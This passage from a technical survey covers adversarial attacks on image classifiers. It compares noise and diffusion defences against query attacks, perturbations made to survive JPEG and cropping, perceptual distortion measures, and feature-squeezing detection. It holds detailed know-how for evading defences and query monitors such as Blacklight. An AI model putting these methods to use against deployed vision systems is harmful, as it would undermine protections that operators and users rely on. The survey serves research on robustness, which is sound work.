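Given only 1,000 queries, Square Attack did better with 100 averaged steps than with 1,000 noisy ones. Averaging didn't help NES at that budget, which is what the formula predicts.

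Feature noise defended better against Square Attack than image noise did. The gap was larger on another network, VGG-19, which kept 23.1% robust accuracy with feature noise and 3.2% with image noise after 10,000 queries at M = 10. But against SignFlip, an attack that uses only labels, image noise did better on the same network, at 86.0% compared with 76.5%.

### The cost in accuracy, and a later test

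In tests by Byun and colleagues, noise of 0.01 lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. Noise of 0.02 lowered it to 87.6% and 73.9%. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned networks on noisy images to tolerate noise of 0.05. On ImageNet, this raised Square Attack's failure rate from 10.1% to 14.6%, but ordinary accuracy was 71.2%. The original network's accuracy was 73.0% with noise of 0.02 and 74.9% without noise.

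In *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) report that adversarially trained networks with Random Noise Defense kept 53.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 18.1% on ImageNet against Square Attack with M = 10 and 100,000 queries. Much of this robustness came from the adversarial training, since the same networks kept 32.2% and 9.8% without the noise. The noise lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 88.7% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.6% to 56.7% on ImageNet.

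They propose either rotating each image by a random angle of up to 10 degrees or cropping it at random and resizing it. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 27.5% with cropping and 25.6% with rotation, and both reduced ordinary accuracy less than noise did. On CIFAR-10, both were within a percentage point of noise.

All these figures depend on an unusual way of counting successes. Ali and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the combined prediction from ten random passes through the network, but the attacker saw only one pass per query. A real system that combined ten passes would presumably return the combined answer. That would give the attacker the benefit of EOT without extra queries, and about 10,000 queries might then be enough. Qin and colleagues warn that majority votes help attackers in this way.

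Ali and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with M = 50, judging success on a single pass. In this test, the robust accuracy of the noise defence fell from 46.1% to 37.4%, compared with 36.1% for the same network without noise. The robust accuracy of random cropping fell from 48.4% to 26.4%, which was worse than no defence.

The benefit of noise also depends heavily on the attack. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) allowed 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.01 lowered the success rate of L2 Bandits from 82.7% to 11.6%, but lowered L∞ Square Attack's only from 99.4% to 80.5%. They argue that attackers can average randomness away, and propose instead changing the returned confidence scores in a fixed way that makes the measured gradient misleading. This lowered Square Attack's success rate to 30.7%,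 but it leaves the top label unchanged, so it can't hinder attacks that use only labels.

### Looking for a cloud of adversarial images

A single adversarial image may fool a random system once and fail the next time. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, search instead for a whole distribution of images, most simply a Gaussian cloud around a centre x′. If y is the correct label, the cloud must satisfy

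$$\mathbb{P}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[f(x'+\eta)\neq y\bigr]\geq p.$$

The attacker chooses the success probability p in advance and sees only labels. The attack has four steps:

1. Find a centre that works. One version uses a surrogate network to push the image away from its original features. Another starts from a random image and moves toward the original by repeated halving.
2. Submit 50 copies of the centre, each with new noise, and count the wrong labels. A standard confidence bound turns the count into a minimum success probability.
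3. Move the centre toward the original as far as the guarantee allows, and test again.
4. Draw images from the finished cloud.

At 95% confidence, ten wrong labels out of 50 guarantee a success probability of just over 10%, and 50 out of 50 guarantee 94%. For Gaussian noise, step 3 can move the centre by at most

$$\|\Delta x'\|_2\leq\sigma\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)-\Phi^{-1}(p)\bigr],$$

where p̲ is the measured minimum and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. In the main experiments, with σ = 0.025 and p = 10%, even a perfect count allows a move of only 0.07. The finished perturbations measured 14 or more on ImageNet, so step 1 largely determines their size.

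The test queries pass through the same random preprocessor as the final image, so the measured probability already includes its effect. Unlike EOT, this attack doesn't need to recover the output the network would produce without noise.

Hong and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with defence noise of 0.02 and a limit of 1,000 queries. The version with a surrogate cut the network's accuracy from 67.0% to 1.7%. It took 154 queries on average, and its changes to the image had an L2 size of 14.0, or about 9 grey levels per value. The version without a surrogate cut accuracy to zero, but it took 603 queries and changed each value by about 21 grey levels. The best competing label-only attack left accuracy at 40.0%. Bandits and Square Attack, which use the network's scores, cut accuracy to 6.7% and 10.4% with at most a few dozen queries, but their L∞ limit was 0.1, twice the limit in the tests by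 Qin and colleagues.

The guarantee is much weaker than these success rates suggest. At p = 10%, it means only that at least one image in ten will work, and the attacker keeps drawing images until one does. In another test, Hong and colleagues required 90% and used σ = 0.1, and the perturbation grew to 41.8, or about 27 grey levels per value, almost all of it from the cloud's noise.

The defence's noise may help this attack because it adds to the attacker's own noise. Noise with standard deviations of 0.025 and 0.02 combines to 0.032, and this wider spread lets noisy samples cross the decision boundary from a centre closer to the original image. The effect is small. Averaged over all datasets and networks, the attack's perturbation was 4.2% smaller with the defence, and it used 2.1% fewer queries. On ImageNet, the surrogate version did slightly worse with the defence's noise.

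The attack also weakens the case for monitoring queries. Each query adds new noise across the whole image. Blacklight, a query monitor, flagged none of these queries, though it caught nearly every run of the other attacks in the same test.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification adds much more noise, up to a preset level, and then removes it with a generative network called a diffusion model. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) explains that this works because adding more noise makes an adversarial image harder to distinguish from its original, so the model rebuilds similar pictures from both. But noise also destroys details that the classifier needs. According to *NADD* (2026), existing purifiers often keep the noise low to preserve image quality, which limits their protection against strong attacks.

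BPDA works poorly here. It usually assumes that preprocessing barely changes the image, or t(x) ≈ x. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG but not of diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean images.

White-box attackers can still break these purifiers by calculating the gradient through the whole denoising process, as *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes about DiffPure, the best-known one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% once the researchers controlled the randomness. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 gradient steps against a weaker, nine-step purifier. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because the purifier sometimes makes the classifier mislabel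 an image it would otherwise get right. The attack also processed only 16 images a day on one data-centre processor.

Few tests isolate query attacks. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) evaluates purifiers with AutoAttack, which includes the query-based Square Attack. But AutoAttack's single score also covers gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't show how well purification resists query attacks alone.

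The earlier results suggest that denoising with a diffusion model would make attacks need more queries. The effect depends on how much the classifier's output still varies after denoising, since that variation replaces ν in the ratio. An attacker could average out the variation or search for a cloud of images, as with simpler noise, but nobody can infer from white-box results how many queries that would take. The defense also adds computation for the operator, because every ordinary image has to go through the diffusion model several times.

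## Can a perturbation be made to survive processing in advance?

An attacker who can't query the target can still plan for preprocessing by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model and favouring changes that better survive compression and resizing. The resulting image must then both survive the target's preprocessing and fool a network other than the surrogate. Few experiments test these two requirements separately.

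### Which changes survive JPEG

JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. As *MetaCloak-JPEG* sets out, the software subtracts 128 from every value, transforms each block b and rounds the result:

$$F=D\,b\,D^{\top},\qquad \hat F_{u,v}=Q_{u,v}\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{F_{u,v}}{Q_{u,v}}\right).$$

D is a fixed matrix of cosine waves. Each number in F is a coefficient that gives the strength of one wave pattern, from the block's average brightness (u = v = 0) to its finest checkerboard (u = v = 7). Q is the rounding step. It is larger for fine patterns and grows as the quality setting falls.

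The cosine transform preserves L2 size, so adding 40 to one coefficient changes a typical pixel in the block by 40/√64 = 5 grey levels. Suppose the step is 10 for a slow gradient and 100 for the finest checkerboard.

| | Slow gradient, step 10 | Finest checkerboard, step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original coefficient | 62, rounds to 60 | 3, rounds to 0 |
| After adding 40 | 102, rounds to 100 | 43, rounds to 0 |
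| Change that survives | 40 | 0 |

A change of 5 grey levels survives in full if it forms a gradient but vanishes if it forms a checkerboard. If the attacker adds 48 instead of 40 to the checkerboard's coefficient, the coefficient becomes 51 and rounds up to 100, which more than doubles the change.

JPEG removes faint perturbations most thoroughly from flat areas. In a block of clear sky, nearly every coefficient except the average is close to zero, so rounding removes a change smaller than half a quantization step. In strong texture, many coefficients already lie between two permitted levels, and a small change can make some of them round to a different level.

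*MetaCloak-JPEG* found that about 95% of the average-brightness coefficient's magnitude survived compression at quality 50, compared with 15–20% for the finest patterns. Other low frequencies also survived far better than the finest patterns, though the paper gives their figure as 80–90% in the text and at least 95% in a caption.

Smooth changes also survive resizing and small shifts. Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels little of a smooth change. A crop that shifts the image by one pixel reverses the sign of a checkerboard pattern at every position but hardly changes a wave that varies slowly across the image.

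Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies isn't enough to guarantee that it survives processing. SimBA-DCT searches low frequencies, yet JPEG compression undid nearly all of its successful attacks in the test by Panebianco and colleagues. SimBA-DCT stops as soon as the label changes, which probably leaves the image so close to the decision boundary that a little rounding moves it back across.

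### Transforming the image during the attack

A transfer attacker can also make the perturbation work on many altered copies of the image. At each step, the attacker makes N random copies and averages the surrogate's gradients over them:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x J\bigl(f_s(T_j(x)),\,y\bigr).$$

Here f_s is the surrogate, J is its error on the correct label y, and T_j is a random transformation. The attacker adds g to a running total from earlier steps, moves every pixel value a fixed amount in the direction of the total's sign, and limits each value's change from the original image to ε. The formula resembles EOT, but the transformations need not match any that the target applies.

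The main methods differ in how they alter the copies:

| Method | Change to each copy |
|---|---|
| DI | Resizes the image randomly and pads the edges |
| TI | Shifts the image |
| SI | Scales all pixel values down, by a half, a quarter and so on |
| Admix | Mixes in a little of a picture from another class |
| SIA | Cuts the image into blocks and transforms each one differently |
| BSR | Shuffles the blocks and rotates them slightly |
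| SID | Resizes at several scales, pads randomly and blends local regions |

The translation-invariant attack (TI) blurs the gradient of a single image, which takes less computation than averaging the gradients of many shifted copies. The two methods give nearly the same result if the network responds similarly to the shifted and original images. Blurring also removes fine detail from the gradient, so it should help the perturbation survive JPEG compression even if it doesn't improve transfer to other models.

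These transformations can help in two ways. First, a surrogate that sees a rotated or stretched picture behaves a little like a different network, so averaging over many such pictures resembles attacking a group of surrogates and discourages the perturbation from relying on quirks of one network. Second, the transformed copies stand in for the output of different preprocessors, so a perturbation that works on all of them relies less on one crop or image size. An attack can benefit much more in one way than the other. For example, shuffling blocks may help with transfer even though no ordinary preprocessor does it.

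### Stretching blocks and tilting the picture

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink*, look for a transformation that moves the network's attention between parts of the picture but keeps the object recognisable. They argue that shuffling blocks moves the attention but damages the object, and that small shifts preserve the object with little effect on attention.

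The attack cuts the picture into strips at random points, resizes the strips and rejoins them, first along one dimension and then along the other. Suppose the cuts divide a width of 224 pixels into strips of 60, 90 and 74. The attacker draws random weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and divides the width in those proportions, which gives 48, 80 and 96 pixels. The first two strips shrink and the third stretches, but the strips stay in their original order.

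*Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) instead makes the picture look as if the camera had moved. On a 299-pixel image, the attacker moves each corner by up to about 90 pixels horizontally and vertically. The four new corner positions determine the eight unknowns of a perspective transformation. In 60% of cases, the attacker restricts the corners so that the result is a simpler change, such as a shift.

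Liang and colleagues computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows how often the perturbed pictures fooled three other networks. ViT and ConViT are transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches and differ more from the ResNet-50 than Inception-v3 does. DI and TI normally use one copy per step.

| Transformation | Copies per step | Inception-v3 | ViT | ConViT |
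|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.0% | 21.1% | 13.7% |
| DI | 1 | 76.1% | 29.7% | 19.8% |
| TI | 1 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 18.9% |
| BSR | 20 | 95.5% | 48.8% | 40.6% |
| SID | 20 | 97.9% | 58.1% | 52.8% |
| Perspective | 20 | 98.1% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| Perspective and SID | 20 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 58.5% |
| OPS, which searches for combinations | 200 | 99.3% | 79.5% | 82.7% |

These differences come partly from the number of copies. When Liang and colleagues restricted their own attack to plain shifts but kept 20 copies, it fooled ViT 43.0% of the time, compared with 31.6% for TI. Elsewhere the paper lists the perspective attack at only 34.5% on the same network, perhaps because that version used fewer copies. OPS did best but took 6.3 seconds per image, while the perspective attack took 0.7.

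Liu and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare attacks at the same number of copies. In a later version of their paper, they compare attacks at 21 copies per step and add a perspective tilt to the stretching. With a ResNet-18 surrogate, the tilted version fooled ViT 69.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the best rival, CWT, and 58.3% for OPS. With a ResNet-101 surrogate, OPS was slightly ahead, at 72.9% against 71.6%.

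Stronger distortion helps only up to a point. In the perspective attack, raising the limit on corner movement from 5% to 30% of the image width increased success on ViT from 46.9% to 60.0%, but with a 45% limit, success fell to 49.8%. Both groups chose their settings by measuring success on the same target networks used for their reported results, which probably inflates their success rates a little.

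### Better transfer is not better survival

To measure survival, an experimenter must keep the target network fixed and add only the preprocessor. Liang and colleagues did this with DiffPure, the diffusion purifier, again taking all the perturbations from the ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Transformation | ViT alone | ViT behind DiffPure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 45.6% | 24.5% | 0.54 |
| BSR | 48.8% | 26.0% | 0.53 |
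| SID | 58.1% | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| Perspective | 60.0% | 30.2% | 0.50 |
| Perspective and SID | 64.5% | 32.9% | 0.51 |

The purifier roughly halved the success rate of every attack. The newer attacks still succeeded more often after purification because they transferred better to begin with, and there is no sign that they withstood purification better. The pattern was similar on ConViT. Some of the remaining successes may be errors caused by the purifier.

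The later version of the stretching paper allows a similar comparison for NRP, a neural network trained to remove perturbations. NRP reduced the success rate of the paper's attack on ViT from 61.0% to 41.4%, so the attack kept 68% of its original success. OPS started lower, at 42.8%, but kept 79%.

Ordinary preprocessing seems to matter less than the choice of surrogate, at least at a perturbation budget as large as ε = 16/255. At that budget, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* that averages gradients over noisy copies and looks for perturbations that still fool the surrogate when changed slightly. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 87.6% of images against a JPEG defence, 89.8% against bit-depth reduction and 91.3% against random resizing and padding. Six other attacks succeeded on 48.8% to 81.4% against JPEG. Without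 a defence, the new attack succeeded on 87.7% to 95.4% of images against six convolutional networks, but on only 56.7% against ViT. How much JPEG reduced its success therefore depends on which network the defence protected.

Against the same JPEG defence, the rival attack NCS succeeded on 71.2% of images with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 98.5% with ResNet-50. The network behind the defence was probably a ResNet, because NCS perturbations computed on ResNet-50 also fooled undefended ResNets almost every time. If so, compression hardly reduced the attack's success rate, and most of the earlier failures came from using the wrong surrogate.

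### The same face, cropped differently

Croft and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, keeping the recognition network (ArcFace) fixed and changing only the face detector used in preprocessing. They used 3,000 photographs of 300 people. An attack succeeded if the system no longer matched the altered photograph to the same person.

The similarity score used to judge a match ranges from −1 to 1, and lower is better for the attacker. The attack LowKey, computed on crops from the detector MTCNN, produced a similarity of −0.58 when the system also used MTCNN, 0.39 when it used OpenCV's detector and 0.56 when it used Dlib's. The attack succeeded more often with Dlib (96%) than with OpenCV (66%), even though the perturbation had less effect on similarity with Dlib. Success rates from different detectors are hard to compare because each system had its own threshold for a match, so the large differences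 in similarity are better evidence that the crop matters.

When Croft and colleagues optimised over several detectors and resizing methods at once, LowKey's success with OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. With the matching detector, success stayed at 100%, but the similarity worsened from −0.58 to −0.17, so the attack lost much of its margin. The detectors used in the optimisation came from the same software library as the target systems' detectors, so the result shows that an attacker can prepare for a list of likely detectors, but it doesn't show that they can prepare for one missing from the list.

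The resizing method mattered in one case. When the attacker computed the perturbation through nearest-neighbour resizing, MIM, a plain momentum attack, barely affected the match, with similarities of 0.87 to 0.99, while LowKey reached about −0.5. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Nearest-neighbour resizing passes gradients to only a few pixels, and LowKey probably spreads the change to the others because it also optimises a blurred copy of the picture.

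Even when an attacker knows the detector, the perturbation itself can shift the crop. The main tests reused the face position from the clean photograph, but a real system would detect the face again in the altered one. When Croft and colleagues did that with MTCNN, the crop moved slightly and LowKey's similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30.

### Optimising through JPEG with full access

The clearest tests of perturbations designed to survive JPEG compression are white-box, which removes the problem of transferring to an unknown model. *MetaCloak-JPEG* uses this approach to protect personal photographs from deepfake training. DreamBooth, a method for customising image generators, needs only four to eight photographs to learn a person's face. The perturbation is meant to disrupt that training even after a social network has compressed the photographs.

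The method calculates gradients through JPEG by applying BPDA only to the rounding step, because the other steps already have usable gradients. Most of the random transformations during optimisation include JPEG. The lowest quality setting falls gradually from 95 to 50 because heavy compression at the start makes the gradients unstable.

With ε = 8/255, the perturbation scored 91.3% on a measure of how well its size and direction survive JPEG compression, up from about 35%. Whether it protects photographs is less certain, because the experiment used only four and never trained DreamBooth on them. The experiment measured how badly an image generator reconstructed the protected pictures, which is also what the method optimises. By that measure, the method beat an earlier tool, PhotoGuard, at all nine quality settings. But its largest lead came at quality 100, where compression does almost nothing,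 so much of the advantage may be unrelated to JPEG. The paper still has a drafting note under the results table to fill in the exact numbers.

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, measure success more directly, also with white-box access. They attack a model that controls a simulated robot arm by placing a visible 32 × 32 pixel patch in its wrist camera's view. Without compression, the patch made the robot fail nearly 100% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced this failure rate to 2%, and including JPEG in the optimisation brought it back up to only 28.7%.

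The patch could change each pixel by any amount, so a limit on pixel changes can't explain the weak recovery. If the software compresses the picture at the size the model receives, the patch covers exactly sixteen JPEG blocks, and the attacker could fill them with patterns that compression leaves almost intact. Either the optimisation failed to find good patterns, or the model is less sensitive to them. An attacker who plans for JPEG can therefore achieve at least 28.7%, and a longer or better-tuned search might do better.

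DRIFT also shows that a patch can survive processing but transfer poorly to another model. Even without compression, patches computed for one version of the robot model made the other version fail only 0.4% to 24.7% of tasks.

### What robustness costs

A perturbation that has to work through several preprocessors can't be ideal for any of them. Suppose that each of K preprocessors has its own best direction of change, that these directions are at right angles, and that the network responds in proportion to the size of the change. A perturbation that treats them all equally has only 1/√K of its full effect through each one, so its L2 size has to grow by a factor of √K to compensate, or threefold for nine preprocessors. Real preprocessors have much in common, so the necessary increase is smaller, but LowKey's loss of margin shows that some increase is still needed.

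Much of the robustness of published transfer attacks comes from their large perturbation budget. At ε = 16/255, they can change each value by up to 16 grey levels, twice the limit in *MetaCloak-JPEG*. Their high success rates through JPEG are weak evidence that perturbations of 2 or 3 levels would survive, because rounding removes smaller changes more easily.

Moving the change to lower frequencies saves some of that budget but can make the change easier to see, because a smooth blotch stands out against a clear sky or a plain wall. Flat areas like these are also where JPEG erases faint, fine changes. The attacker then has to use a smoother or stronger change there, or leave the flat areas alone and put more of the perturbation into textures such as grass or hair, where fine noise blends in.

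## When can a person or a detector notice the change?

Imagine a 224 × 224 colour photograph with grass in the lower half and clear sky above. One attacker adds fine random speckle to the grass, moving every colour value there up or down by 4 grey levels. Another adds speckle only to a 56 × 28 patch of sky, moving each value by 16 levels. Both perturbations have an L2 size of 4.3, but most people would probably miss the first and see the second.

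L0 wrongly ranks the sky patch as the smaller change, because the second attacker changed only 4,704 values and the first changed 75,264. L∞ ranks this pair correctly, but it gives the same result for a change of 16 levels on one blade of grass as for 16 levels across the whole patch. All three measures are Lp norms, which treat a perturbation as a list of numbers in no particular order. If the first attacker moved the speckle from the grass to the sky, none of the three would change. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, object to Lp norms for this reason and because the norms don't account for how human vision works.

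### Why texture hides noise

The grass hides the speckle through visual masking, in which a busy pattern makes another pattern on top of it harder to see. People notice differences between neighbouring points more than absolute brightness. If the brightness of the grass has a standard deviation of 30 levels, adding speckle with a standard deviation of 4 raises the total to only 30.3. In a sky with a standard deviation of 1, the same speckle raises the total to 4.1.

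Texture masks noise best when the two have about the same grain, so a wide, smooth blotch can still show against fine grass. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) compared images from several query attacks and found that Bandits, which changes most of the pixels, made pictures look noisy, especially where the background was a single colour.

### What the image-quality scores measure

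Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the simplest alternative to the norms. For an image with n values on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{n}{\|\delta\|_2^2}.$$

A higher PSNR means less distortion. Both perturbations in the example have a PSNR of 39.1 decibels because they have the same L2 norm, which determines PSNR for images of the same size.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images through a small window that slides across them. In each window, it calculates

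$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},$$

where x is the original and y the altered image, μ is the average brightness, σ² is the variance and σ_xy is the covariance. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical windows score 1. Because the formula sets the noise against the variation already present, it captures some masking. In the example, windows on the grass score about 0.99 and windows on the sky patch about 0.19. But the final score is an average over the whole picture, and the patch covers only a thirty-second of it, so the totals are 0.996 and 0.975. Many papers report 1 − SSIM, so that lower is better.

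Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes the original and altered images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. It can pick up changes in texture or shape that a pixel-by-pixel comparison misses. However, attackers design the altered images to fool neural networks, so the LPIPS score may be unreliable too.

Most apparent distortion (MAD) assumes that people look at faint and obvious damage differently. With faint damage, they search for the flaw, so MAD estimates whether they could see it, allowing for masking. With obvious damage, they judge how much the picture's appearance has changed, so MAD compares the statistics of its patterns at several scales. It then combines the two results:

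$$\mathrm{MAD}=d_{\text{detect}}^{\,\alpha}\;d_{\text{appear}}^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

The weight α is close to 1 for faint damage and falls as the damage gets worse.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Fezza and colleagues tested 15 such scores and the three norms against human ratings. They took 12 ImageNet photographs and ran six gradient-based attacks on each at five strengths, which gave 360 altered images. Eighteen people saw each one beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The table shows how strongly each score and norm correlated with the average ratings.

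| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD came first on both counts. Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable, but in their results L∞ did much worse than L2, and L2 ranked the images better than SSIM did. L∞ probably did badly because some of the attacks change nearly every value by the full amount, while others change only a few values that much.

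The correlations are also high partly because the images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, and almost any measure can distinguish those extremes. An attacker needs a measure that can rank faint perturbations, which a high correlation over the full range doesn't guarantee.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because slightly rotating or shifting a 32 × 32 image can produce an L2 distance of nearly 16 while the image looks much the same.

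To show that a small distance isn't sufficient for an altered image to look like its original, the researchers asked 399 people to name what small pictures showed. For the L2 test, they made two sets of adversarial images from CIFAR-10, all at a distance of 6 from their originals. One set started from versions with high SSIM and the other from versions with low SSIM. People correctly named 93% of the originals, 89% of the high-SSIM set and 57% of the low-SSIM set. In the L∞ test, at a distance of 0.1, they correctly named 79% of the high-SSIM set and 36% of the low-SSIM set. For L0, a researcher manually changed about 4.5% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, and people then read only 3% of the digits correctly.

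These are large changes. An L2 distance of 6 on such a small picture is about 28 grey levels per value, so the results are little evidence about perturbations of 2 or 3 levels. Sharif and colleagues also tested whether people could still name the object, which they often can even when the picture is obviously damaged. SSIM can fail too. A slightly transformed picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against its original, while a portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face.

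A more recent study, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker agreement between scores and people. It tested six attacks with no limit on pixel changes, three that recolour the picture and three that alter it with diffusion models. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, one at a time and without the originals, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The study then compared these ratings with 15 scores, including MAD, SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, by checking how closely each score's ranking of the images from a single attack matched people's. The best, a newer score called TOPIQ, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 on one attack and less than 0.3 on the other five.

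Part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.3 comes from the study design. Images from a single attack differ less in quality than images chosen to cover the whole scale, and some had very few ratings. For the recolouring attack NCF, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image. But the diffusion attack AdvPP had about ten ratings per image, and its best correlation was still only 0.10. MAD is therefore reasonable for comparing noise-like perturbations of very different strengths, but not for deciding whether a particular recoloured or redrawn image would pass as real.

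None of the six attacks produced images that passed as unmodified. To count as passing, Fazlija and colleagues required statistical evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differed by less than 0.2 points. This is stricter than the usual test, which can miss a real difference if a study has too few participants. AdvPP came closest, with an average rating of −0.52 for altered images and 0.59 for real ones, but it fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. NCF fooled it on 92%, and its altered images averaged −1.69. The classifier was adversarially trained, so the attacks probably had to make larger changes than they would need against an ordinary network.

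### How large a change do people notice?

Experimenters usually state a budget ε, so it helps to know which budgets people can see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others with ε at 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. People did poorly at the smallest budgets but flagged more than half of the images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8.

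*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a different result for faces. Volunteers saw 30 pairs of high-resolution photographs at each budget and had to pick the altered one. At a budget of 4 levels, they did no better than chance, even though seeing the original should have made the task easier. The attack and the subject of the images both differed, so either could explain the disagreement.

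Some attacks can be much easier to see than others, even at the same number of levels. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people flagged only 42% of one attack's images at 16 levels and 27% at 8, although they knew that some of the images were altered. The paper also compared four attacks at 16 levels by showing ten people 40 images each, all of them altered, and asking them to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, these percentages show which attacks are easier to see, but not how many images people would have noticed if they could choose any number.

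Viewing time also affects whether people notice a change. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) gave volunteers two seconds to compare an altered image with its original, and faint noise is easier to miss in that time than in a longer look. A budget of 8 or 16 levels, common in work on transfer attacks, therefore doesn't guarantee that a change is invisible.

### Spending queries on a less visible change

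An attacker can include a visibility score in the search itself. Li and Chen's attack, which later work calls TVDBA, uses the target model's confidence scores and tries to minimise

$$L=\max\Bigl(0,\;f_y(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x+\delta)\Bigr)+\lambda\,d(x,x+\delta).$$

Here f_k is the target's score for label k, and y is the original label. The first term is the margin that Square Attack also uses, and it reaches zero when the label changes. The second term is a perceptual distance d, normally 1 − SSIM, weighted by λ. The attacker calculates d locally, so it uses no queries.

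For each pixel, the attacker keeps three probabilities: for raising it by ε, lowering it by ε and leaving it alone. All three colours of a pixel change together. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Take the best perturbation so far and draw new values for a square covering 1% of the pixels.
2. Submit the image and calculate L.
3. If L is lower than the previous best, make the drawn values more likely in future. If it is higher, make them less likely.
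4. Stop when the label changes.

Li and Chen tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The results below are for ResNet-50. In the last row, the attacker searches for a suitable λ for each image.

| Weight λ | Success rate | Average queries | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 356 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 100% | 401 | 0.076 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 1,395 | 0.036 |
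| 200 | 92.2% | 2,534 | 0.025 |
| Chosen per image | 100% | 7,678 | 0.009 |

Setting λ to 10 lowers the distortion by 16% and takes only 13% more queries. Setting it to 200 lowers the distortion by 73%, but takes seven times as many queries and fails on one image in 13. The attack optimizes SSIM and is also judged by it, which could make the attack look better than it is, but LPIPS and a measure of colour difference also fell as λ rose.

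On the same network, Square Attack needed only 62 queries but had a distortion of 0.279. Li and Chen's attack reached 0.091 even without the perceptual term (λ = 0), so that term doesn't explain most of the difference. When Li and Chen added the same SSIM term to Square Attack, its distortion fell only to 0.268. Unlike Square Attack, their attack starts from the clean image and can leave pixels unchanged.

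They also showed ten people an original image with two altered versions, one from their attack and one from a rival. The participants found the first less noticeable 82.1% of the time and saw no difference 10.0% of the time. The test used the variant of the attack that chooses λ for each image. This variant used over 7,000 queries, so the result partly reflects a larger query budget. The test shows only that the change was less visible than the rivals' changes, not that it was invisible.

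The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so its images may be as fragile under JPEG compression as SimBA-DCT's.

### Detection by comparing predictions

Software can check for an attack without judging how the picture looks. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run the classifier on the submitted image and on simplified copies, for example with fewer grey levels or with a median filter. For each copy, they add up the absolute differences between its label probabilities and those of the submitted image, which gives a score from 0 to 2. They use the highest score.

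Suppose a clean image gets 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and its simplified copy gets 85% and 15%. The score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. An adversarial image gets 15% for "cat" and 85% for "dog", but its simplified copy, which loses the perturbation, gets 90% and 10%. The score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The threshold for ImageNet was about 1.21, so the detector flags only the adversarial image.

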